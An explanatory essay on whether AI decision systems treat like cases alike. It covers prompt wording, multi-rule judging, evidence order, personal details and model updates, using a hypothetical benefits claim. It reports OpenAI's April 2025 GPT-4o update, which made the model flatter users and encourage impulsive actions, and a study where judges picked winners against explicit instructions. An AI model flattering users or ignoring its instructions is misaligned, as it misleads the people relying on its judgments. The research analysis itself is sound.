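*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring answers too rigidly. Some scoring programs look for an exact phrase and mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently. Others compare only the probabilities of the permitted answers, as Sclar and colleagues mostly did. A new layout may make the model more likely to begin with "The answer is" than with "B", which makes the probability of "B" a poor guide to its choice.

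"Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs" tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates under rigid scoring. When another language model judged the complete answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. This is strong evidence that some of the most dramatic older findings of sensitivity to wording were due to the scoring method.

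The same paper's results on individual questions are less reassuring for anyone deciding individual cases. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 27 percent of the questions, whether the answer was correct depended on which of the twelve templates was used. The rest were answered correctly under all twelve or incorrectly under all twelve. The share of questions with this consistency ranged from 88 percent for short factual questions to 52 percent for graduate-level science.

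Hua and colleagues present the 73 percent as a sign of stability, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare models by their average scores. It would be a poor result for a benefits agency. Twelve templates are a demanding test, but a large agency could easily have twelve caseworkers with different writing styles.

Rigid scoring can also do harm outside the laboratory. If the agency's software treats every answer other than "accept" as a refusal, it will wrongly send Novak a refusal letter when the model writes "Good cause exists", even though the model's judgment has been consistent.

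Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found an effect that this kind of scoring error cannot easily explain. They tested 25 judge models, which had to choose from a small set of labels such as YES and NO. Each model judged every item twice under each of two wordings of the instruction. They then subtracted the agreement between identical runs from the agreement between wordings. For example, if a judge agreed with itself 97 percent of the time on identical prompts and 92 percent across wordings, rewording would have lowered its agreement by five points.

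Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the researchers' tasks, and on two the loss was large enough to matter in practice by their own threshold. Rating a summary's coherence from one to five was the least stable task, with roughly three times the loss of the next worst. It remained the least stable when the researchers reduced the five ratings to two. An agency that asks a model to grade the strength of an excuse should probably expect less consistent answers than one that asks a factual yes-or-no question.

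Their work also shows how easily a test can produce false flips. They withdrew an earlier version after reviewers found, among other mistakes, that one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that understood both instructions looked inconsistent. The subtraction in the new version also has a weakness, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about a judge on a task if it agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time.

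Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs does not remove the effect of wording. The same paper reports that in Yagubyan's experiment, with 50 runs per question, switching between equivalent instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. Voting reduces random variation between runs, but if a wording pushes the model toward refusal, more runs with that wording will not correct for it.

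### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from counting. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, 15 to 30 percent of the questions got more than one answer. That looks much worse than six flips in 100 pairs, but five paraphrases give a model five chances to flip. If each changed the answer independently with probability $p$, the share of questions with more than one answer would be

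$$1-(1-p)^5$$

which is 14 percent when $p$ is 3 percent and 30 percent when $p$ is 7 percent. So the two results may be quite close. A regulator that sets a maximum flip rate would have to say how many rewordings it has in mind.

The effect of wording also depends on the model. Among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among the smaller ones, the least accurate were often the most consistent, because they kept repeating the same wrong answers. It is therefore plausible that current models handle simple paraphrases better than those of 2023, although Faghih and colleagues still found many changed answers in 2026.

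Reasoning does not clearly make verdicts more stable when the wording changes, although it seemed to reduce flips on identical input. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, and changes to the instructions still flipped 19.4 percent of the models' verdicts.

The closeness of the case and the kind of change probably explain much of the remaining difference. A factual question has one right answer, which a strong model rates well above the alternatives, so a paraphrase that keeps every fact and a similar tone is unlikely to change the model's answer. Many Reddit conflicts have no obvious verdict, and a new narrator or a rearranged prompt may affect the answer much more than a simple paraphrase does. Novak's claim resembles the Reddit posts more than the factual questions, since "good cause" is vague and a caseworker may retell her story. Good results on simple paraphrases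 are therefore weak evidence that the decision on her claim would be stable.

### Training models on reworded questions

Developers can try to train a model to ignore wording by having it answer several versions of a question and adjusting it so that its answers agree more often. *RoParQ* (2025) does this with reworded questions from standard tests, and reports that small models became about as robust as larger ones. But it measures how much a model's accuracy varies between versions, so it could miss changes in individual answers that cancel out.

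Other methods make the answers agree in different ways. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for varying its answers less between versions of a prompt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains models without an answer key, which would suit an agency with many old files but few verified decisions. The danger is that a model can score perfectly on agreement by giving the same wrong answer every time.

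Training could also teach a model to ignore differences in wording that matter. If the training data wrongly pairs "in hospital" with "admitted overnight" as paraphrases, the model may learn to ignore a distinction that the agency's guidance depends on. It would then apply the rule less accurately, even though it would pass a paraphrase test more easily.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, tries to draw this line. It proposes training the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's background, so that it responds the same way when the background is irrelevant to the task but still uses legitimate context. Novak's name is irrelevant, but a disability that makes it hard to use a telephone could well be relevant to good cause. Someone who understands the rule has to sort such details before training starts.

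*Flip-Flop Consistency* describes an earlier method that includes a partial safeguard. The method makes the model's internal representations more similar when only the instruction's wording changes, and less similar when the instruction stays the same but the input and answer change. An agency could adapt this by pairing Novak's file with a copy in which she comes home on day 12. The model would learn to give one decision across all rewordings of the original file and, if the rule requires it, another across all rewordings of the copy.

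## Is a rule applied the same way whatever surrounds it?

Language models often apply the same rule to the same facts differently depending on what else is in the prompt. The clearest evidence is for the effect of adding other rules. A model that finds a violation when it checks one rule alone may not find it when that rule is part of a long list. The order of the evidence, irrelevant facts about a person and other questions in the same request can also change the outcome.

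### One rule, then 57

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system. They simplified OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, to 57 short rules such as "Do not lie" and "Be warm". Each judge model checked every exchange against each rule in a separate request, then against all 57 in one request. For each rule, the model could answer yes (a violation), no or unsure. The team ran every request five times to allow for chance.

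A response that breaks any one rule breaks the set, so the verdict on the set should equal the strictest verdict on any single rule. If yes counts as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0, a model is inconsistent on case $s$ when

$$Y_C(s)\neq\max_{c_i\in C}Y_{c_i}(s)$$

where $Y_C(s)$ is its verdict on the whole set $C$ and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ its verdict on rule $c_i$ alone.

In one exchange, a tired parent asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep and wanted no lecture about consulting doctors. The AI system gave a dose range and added, "I'd probably try it for a few weeks". One of the 57 rules allows information but forbids regulated advice, such as medical advice. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the answer against that rule alone, it found a violation (a verdict of 1, the strictest from any single rule) because the answer recommended a specific dose for a particular child. When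 it checked all 57 rules together, it considered the same issue, noted "maybe a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer", and found no violation (a verdict of 0).

Depending on the model, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9 to 78.9 percent) had a significantly different violation rate inside the full set. Almost all the shifts were toward leniency. Many of the largest involved style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", but the models also became more lenient about preventing imminent harm and staying within an agreed scope of action.

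Inconsistency also grew with the number of rules. The models were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases with two rules and on 40 to 80 percent with all 57.

Some growth would be unsurprising even if the surrounding rules had no effect. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of rules when it checks them one at a time, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 57 rules in 68 percent of harmless exchanges. Liao and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the middle verdict from five runs, which removes most random errors, and the inconsistency barely changed. But that check would not catch a judge that is consistently too strict. There is no agreed set of correct verdicts for a rule like "Be warm", and a model that considers only that rule may well be too demanding about it.

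The lenient verdict is harder to defend for some of the safety rules. In another exchange, a woman who described herself as "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take over driving from her drunker husband, and the AI system told her to do so immediately. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illegal behavior when it checked only the rule against doing so. When given all 57 rules at once, the same model described the advice as "encouraging safe behavior".

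### Where the verdict changes

The model's verdicts on individual rules had already changed before it combined them into a verdict on the whole set of 57. The researchers tested this with a prompt that made the model write down a verdict on every rule before its verdict on the set. If the model had judged the rules correctly and then made mistakes in combining the results, its final verdict would often have contradicted its own list, but it almost never did.

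Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with grading criteria in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They had models grade medical conversations against up to ten criteria, separately and then together. Qwen3-32B's two verdicts on a criterion matched 89 percent of the time, but all the verdicts matched in only 36 percent of conversations, and one mismatch is enough to change a conversation's results. Identical reruns agreed at least 98 percent of the time, so chance explains little of the disagreement. In one example, grading the criteria together raised one score and lowered another, so it may not always make a model more lenient.

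### Is this just normal legal interpretation?

A lawyer could reply that a rule's meaning should depend on its context. American lawyers have a "whole-text canon", under which they read a legal text as a whole, and a "harmonious-reading canon", under which they prefer readings that make its provisions compatible. A benefits official who read the good-cause exception without the rest of the manual would be doing the job badly.

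Liao and colleagues accept that neighboring rules can properly affect each other. They object that a judge model gives one rule less weight without anyone having decided that it should, whereas the law handles such interactions openly, for example through the US Constitution's rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. This slightly overstates how open the law is, since human judges also weigh provisions intuitively. But they usually have to publish their reasons, which a higher court can correct.

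The defense also works only if the neighboring rules are relevant. Yu and colleagues had models score a set of research questions from 0 to 4, then added criteria written for other conversations. Qwen3-32B kept all its original scores on only 20 percent of the questions. This is a strict test, since even a one-point change counted, but no canon of interpretation justifies changing a score because of a criterion that belongs to another case.

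*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows how a model can set priorities that nobody gave it. Suppose one travel plan meets some of a client's criteria and a second plan meets the others. The first plan wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. If a judge picks a winner without stating its weights, the paper calls this "silent value completion." In one test, the instructions required judges to withhold a verdict when criteria conflicted. All 577 unsupported picks that stayed the same when the order changed went to the response that met more criteria, although the instructions ruled out deciding that way.

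### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Liao and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that encouraged the model to consider each rule in turn and one that forced it to write out every verdict. The table gives the share of cases on which each model was inconsistent.

| Judge model | Plain | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
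| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Forcing models to write out their verdicts helped three of them and made two worse. Encouragement helped three models significantly and harmed none, but the lowest inconsistency rate in the table was still 38 percent.

Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full set matched the verdicts it had originally given on single rules. On new cases, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. It changed 36.4 percent of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7 percent of those on single rules, so it had mostly learned to judge the set as strictly as the separate rules. The researchers say they could equally have trained it to judge single rules as leniently as the set. The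 training method doesn't determine which reading is right, so someone has to choose.

The same method also reduced inconsistency in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but afterwards that model found a violation in almost every case.

The third remedy rewrites the rules instead of changing the judge. A program called RuleForge has a language model invent cases on which readings of the rules differ, then amend the rules until the readings agree more often. The two best rewrites made Gemma consistent on 17.8 and 21.4 percent of new cases where it had been inconsistent. They also made it inconsistent on 4.0 percent where it had been consistent. Most of the original inconsistency probably remained, since Gemma's inconsistency rate had been around 70 percent.

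Both rewrites added explicit priorities between rules. One puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules, but OpenAI's original document ranks its most important rules above user instructions, so users cannot override them. The simplified list had left out that ranking, and the researchers judged both rewrites to be valid readings of the list. This example shows why a person has to check the result, and the researchers also warn that RuleForge should not run without human supervision.

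Stating priorities clearly does not guarantee consistency either. When the researchers restored OpenAI's five-level ranking, inconsistency fell for three models, rose for two and did not change significantly for the sixth. Even when they did not count missed violations below the top level, every model was inconsistent on at least 20 percent of cases.

### The good-cause rule inside the manual

Suppose Anna Novak's agency gives its model only the 30-day reporting rule and the good-cause exception, and asks whether she broke the rule. The model classifies her case as a violation because she could have telephoned from the ward. The agency then puts its whole manual in the prompt, including the rules on residence, income, identity and fraud, and asks whether she broke any of them. If its model behaves like the six in the experiment, it is now more likely to find no violation. Grace Okafor, whose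 local office still uses the short prompt, loses her benefit on the same facts.

However, Novak may not get leniency. In the experiment, "yes" always meant a violation, so the results cannot show whether a long list makes models more forgiving or just less likely to answer yes about any one item. If the second explanation is right, the full manual could hurt her, because a model checking a long list of possible excuses might overlook good cause.

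The agency could put the good-cause question in a separate request, with only the rules that the exception refers to, such as a definition of a hospital stay. Liao and colleagues did much the same in their single-rule tests, where they attached any rule that the target rule mentioned. The drawback is that a manual with 57 rules would need 57 requests for each claim. Some agencies might instead use software that searches the manual and inserts the passages it finds relevant to each claim. That would take fewer requests, but the software could then surround the good-cause rule with different passages for Novak's file than for Okafor's.

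Amending the manual could also change decisions on matters the amendment doesn't mention. A new paragraph on fraud penalties, for example, might affect decisions about late reports. The agency would notice only if it reran old late-reporting cases, which it has no obvious reason to do after changing the fraud rules.

### The order of the evidence

Novak's file might contain a discharge letter that supports her and phone records showing that she made calls from the ward. The order of the two documents should not matter. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either only after both passages or after each one. An earlier study had given the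 same cases to Polish judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and laypeople. The table shows the average final ratings.

| Rater | One rating, innocent passage last | One rating, guilty passage last | Two ratings, innocent passage last | Two ratings, guilty passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |

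Both models, like the people, rated defendants as guiltier when the incriminating passage came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. Asking for an early rating increased the effect in both models and the people, which matters for any system that makes an assessment before it has read the whole file. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely changed the pattern.

Instructions to be careful did not solve the problem. Telling the models to take their time reduced the order effect by about a third of a point in GPT-4o but had no reliable effect in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the order effect by about 0.4 points.

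The study collected ratings rather than verdicts, so it has no flip rate. A shift of a quarter of a point changes a decision only if the case is already close to the threshold, but GPT-4o's largest gap, 1.8 points, could change many more. An agency can treat claimants alike in this respect by arranging every file in the same order, although always putting the agency's evidence last could disadvantage all of them.

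### Irrelevant personal details

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one detail at a time in Chinese criminal cases and asked 16 models to sentence the defendant. The details included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast online. The team left out crimes where a detail could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. At temperature zero, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15 percent of cases on average.

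That figure probably overstates the effect of the details, because the models might sometimes have given different sentences to identical files. It also includes changes of any size. The evidence of bias is stronger, since the team looked for shifts in a consistent direction. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at temperature zero showed more such shifts than chance would explain. When the defendant's sex had a significant effect, models were generally more lenient toward women. When household registration had a significant effect, they tended to be harsher toward people from rural areas. Both patterns match earlier findings about human courts.

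The level of the court was one of the details that produced the most bias in the models' sentences. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model trained on court documents may have learned to associate higher courts with longer sentences. The models with the least consistent sentences showed fewer significant biases, perhaps because random variation hid them.

Most of these models were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning. Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* used ten sets of dilemmas, with only demographic details varying within each set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different verdicts within one set, both with and without reasoning. GPT-5.5 did so in two sets without reasoning and one with it.

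### Several questions in one request

An agency can save money by asking about Novak's residence, income and good cause in one request. The contract study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that combining questions can change the answers. They asked about a statement alone, then with 16 other statements visible. They then had the model answer all 17, with the original statement either first or last. Moving it from first to last changed 14 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 90 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong, and accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. None of Jev's answers changed.

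Some of these models change their answers even when the request is identical, so the researchers ran a control on four of them. Each model answered 30 questions twelve times in identical requests and twelve times in a mix of the four arrangements. The table shows how many questions got the same answer all twelve times.

| Model | Identical requests | Mixed arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 27 |
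| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 23 |
| Jev | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 22 |

The arrangement clearly mattered for Sonnet, but the drops for Gemini and Terra are too small to conclude much from. Sonnet's average accuracy was slightly higher with the mixed arrangements, at 85.3 percent against 82.5 percent. An agency that batches its questions should at least ask every claimant the same questions in the same order.

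## What happens to decisions when the model is updated?

An update usually corrects some of the old model's mistakes and introduces new ones, even when the new model is more accurate overall. An agency may also not know that anything has changed, because vendors can make substantial changes without changing the model's name.

### What can change under the same name

A model's weights are the numbers its developers adjust in training. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind each model ID stay fixed. It also warns that the software around them, including safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. The table lists the main things that can change, with an invented example of how each might affect Anna Novak's claim.

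| What changes | Possible effect on Novak's claim |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training lowers the score of "accept" on the same file |
| System prompt, the standing instructions placed before each request | A new line about caution makes the model demand more evidence |
| Safety filter | The filter blocks her file because the discharge letter mentions an overdose |
| Retrieval data, the documents that software looks up and adds to the prompt | The search finds new guidance on hospital stays, or misses the old guidance |
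| Serving software and hardware | Different rounding tips a near-tie the other way |
| Alias, a name the vendor can point at a newer version | A different model reads her file from Monday |

Changes to the serving system can alter many of a model's decisions. Schmalbach's *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility* describes an unusually bad case from a 2026 study called DriftBench, in which nearly 24 percent of safe-or-unsafe labels flipped after one upgrade.

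Aliases also cause confusion. Before the 4.6 generation, a short name such as "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for Anthropic's most recent dated snapshot of that model. Newer names have no date, but each refers to a fixed snapshot. IntuitionLabs' *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026), a guide for drug companies, says these newer names can switch to another model without notice. Anthropic calls this a common misconception. Google does offer "latest" names that switch models, and according to the same guide, it gives at least two weeks' notice by email.

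If a model name can be reassigned to a new version, behavior under that name can change a lot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart. By the second test, its long conversations showed the opposite balance between helpful and harmful behavior.

### Retirement dates

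A snapshot protects an agency from a silent switch only until the vendor retires it, after which requests to it fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialized variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 will shut down on December 11, 2026, after sixteen months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months. If the agency had used GPT-5 to refuse Novak in the model's first month and her appeal came up a year and a half later, the agency normally couldn't rerun her file on that model. However, OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again.

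This problem may soon affect the British asylum tools, which run on GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down on January 14, 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Luna instead. OpenAI gave three months' notice and does not explain why its six-month minimum did not apply. The Home Office gets the model through Microsoft, which has its own retirement schedule. IntuitionLabs reports that Microsoft automatically upgrades standard deployments when a model is retired unless the customer has turned this off, so a different model could start summarizing interviews.

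Agencies can lose access to settings as well as models. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026. An agency that moves to that version can no longer request a temperature of zero, even if it keeps the same model.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model decided correctly and the new one decides wrongly. Suppose an agency tests both models on 1,000 claims with known answers, and the models can only accept or refuse each claim.

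| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent, but 120 people get a different decision, and for 50 of them the new decision is wrong.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as a share of all cases:

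$$\text{NFR}=\frac{n_-}{N}=\frac{50}{1000}=5\%$$

where $n_-$ is the number of negative flips and $N$ the number of cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 50/900, or 5.6 percent. A contract that limits the rate has to say which it means.

As in the Article 15 example, accuracy figures alone do not determine how many decisions changed. With these two figures, the number could be anywhere from 20 to 180.

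Yan and colleagues also showed that flips can occur without any meaningful change to the model. They compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers they started from. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent of the images. Training can produce many different sets of weights that make about the same number of mistakes, but on different cases.

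When more than two decisions are possible, the negative flip rate misses some changes. If the old model sets Novak's benefit $40 too low and the new one sets it $60 too low, the change is not a negative flip because the old answer was already wrong. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) propose a second measure, which counts every changed answer that is wrong under the new model.

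### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of updates, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9 percent of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, and 12.2 percent of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers between snapshots. Rerunning the same snapshot changed only 2.8 percent (March) or 7.0 percent (June), so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

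A test with prime numbers drew most of the public attention and seemed to confirm users' suspicions that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability. Models get their abilities mainly from their expensive initial training, and vendors regularly adjust their behavior afterwards with cheaper fine-tuning.

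Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to a later version of the study and still found that accuracy fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. I doubt that this rebuts Narayanan and Kapoor, who had excluded numbers with small factors such as 2 and 5. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in Chen and colleagues' range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84 percent without testing any other factor.

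The distinction between ability and behavior would not help Novak much. If a model cannot work out whether her excuse is good enough, an update could change its guess from "accept" to "refuse". She would then lose her benefit even though the model is no less able than before.

An update can also break software that reads the model's answers. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, 70 percent of the June programs passed their tests, up from 52 percent in March.

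### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and then reversed the update, without changing the model's name. It had already made five major updates under that name since May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update of April 24 and 25 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

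The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

OpenAI did not publish a flip rate, so nobody can say how many decisions the update would have changed. But an official who typed "I don't think this was good cause, do you agree?" was probably more likely to get a "yes" that weekend than the week before. The vendor's tests missed a change that hundreds of millions of people could encounter, so an agency can hardly rely on them to detect changes in how a model interprets the good-cause rule.

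### Recent measurements

Few public studies have measured how often judgments flip between successive versions of a model, and most of them use open models rather than the leading commercial ones. The most useful is Zhang and Yang's *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026). They had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then compared which proposals each version would put in its top 30 percent. They also measured the gap between each version's scores for sound and flawed proposals.

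| Update | Change in the top 30 percent | Gap between sound and flawed proposals (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The new versions of Qwen and Gemma were better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, but they still changed more than a third of the selection. Some of this is chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and proposals near the cutoff move easily. Mistral changed 59 percent of its selection, which is alarming because two random selections of 30 percent would differ by 70 percent on average. Its new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score but wrote specific reasons for each, so someone who read only a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem.

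Zhang and Yang found that Qwen became more lenient when updated, while Gemma became stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals but not clearly so on the wider pool. These results contradict many engineers' assumption that newer judges are stricter. An agency could not fix such changes by moving the pass mark. When Zhang and Yang used a single formula to convert old scores into new ones, this removed less than 8 percent of the variation between individual proposals.

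The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of the new Mistral's scores but made no difference to the old version's. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used two prompts to study how successive versions of six model families judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Many judgments changed between versions, and in nearly all the families, far more correct judgments became incorrect under one prompt than under the other. An agency that keeps its old prompt may therefore be testing the new model with a prompt that suits it poorly.

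Sheng and Lu found no reliable way to predict which cases will flip when a model is updated. They tested six updates of small open models on exam questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions, but comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain the negative flips, and explained them less well on harder tasks. An agency that sent a person only the cases where the old model had low confidence would therefore miss some negative flips.

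### Changing vendors

Switching to another company's model is the largest kind of update. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, published in Rizner and written by a co-author of the study it describes, covers 158,388 responses from five models to a classic question in contract law, whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if damages would fully compensate the other side.

GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 percent. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breach became profitable, about $2,001. Rizner suggests the models differed in their norms rather than their arithmetic. Lawyers disagree in the same way. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a contract obliges you only to perform or pay damages, while Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberate breach wrongs the other party even if she receives damages.

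The models recommended breach 8.9 percentage points more often on average when the contract stated the damages in advance, although on Shiffrin's view such a clause doesn't change how wrong it is to break a promise. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left GPT-5 at 100 percent. A company that switched vendors and kept its prompt could find that the same instruction had the opposite effect.

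The study is narrower than the number of responses suggests, since they all come from variations on one question. Rizner also works for Filevine, a legal technology company. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and GPT-5 is about to be retired, so the gap between current models may be larger or smaller. But the difference is hard to dismiss, because on these facts switching from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.1 would have reversed about 96 percent of the recommendations.

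Rizner recommends that parties who expect to use AI consider naming a "model of record" in their contract. That could work for a sale next month, but a model named in a ten-year lease would probably become unavailable long before the lease ended, unless the parties chose an open model and kept a copy.

### Keeping the old model

An agency that runs an open model can keep the weights indefinitely, which no customer of a closed model can do. To keep decisions consistent, it also has to preserve the serving software and perhaps the hardware, since Suzuki's deterministic system changed 30 of 650 labels when run on a different chip.

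Keeping the old model also preserves its mistakes. In the example with 1,000 claims, 70 people whose claims the new model would have decided correctly would still get wrong decisions. If the agency switched and then went back, it would correct 50 decisions and make 70 others wrong.

### Running both models

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. An agency can do this with old files, or by shadow testing, in which the new model receives copies of live claims while the old one still makes the decisions. An agency that waits for Anthropic's 60-day notice before it starts testing has little time to do this.

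Comparing the models' decisions makes human review much more efficient. In the example, officials would need to read only the 120 claims on which the models disagree to learn that the new model is right on 70 and the old one on 50. Both models are right on about 97 percent of the other 880, but the review would miss the 30 claims that both get wrong, so officials should also check a sample of the claims on which the models agree.

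As with rewordings, the agency should rerun each model on identical files, which Kaplan calls a null test, to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

An agency should also use the same reasoning settings in testing as in real decisions. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent, but with reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as that share grew. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, so they may not resemble the effects of a vendor's update. Still, an agency that tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could see changes that its tests missed.

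### Training new models to keep old answers

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the usual measure of error:

$$L=L_{\text{error}}+\lambda\sum_i(\alpha+\beta c_i)D_i$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on case $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constant $\alpha$ sets a basic penalty for any difference, $\beta$ adds more where the old model was right, and $\lambda$ weights the whole penalty. In one image test, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate stayed at about 30 percent.

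Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 on a test that involved choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy barely changed, but 10.3 percent of all answers flipped from right to wrong. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to imitate the new model when the adapter's own prediction was correct and the old model when it was not. This cut negative flips by about 40 percent and raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

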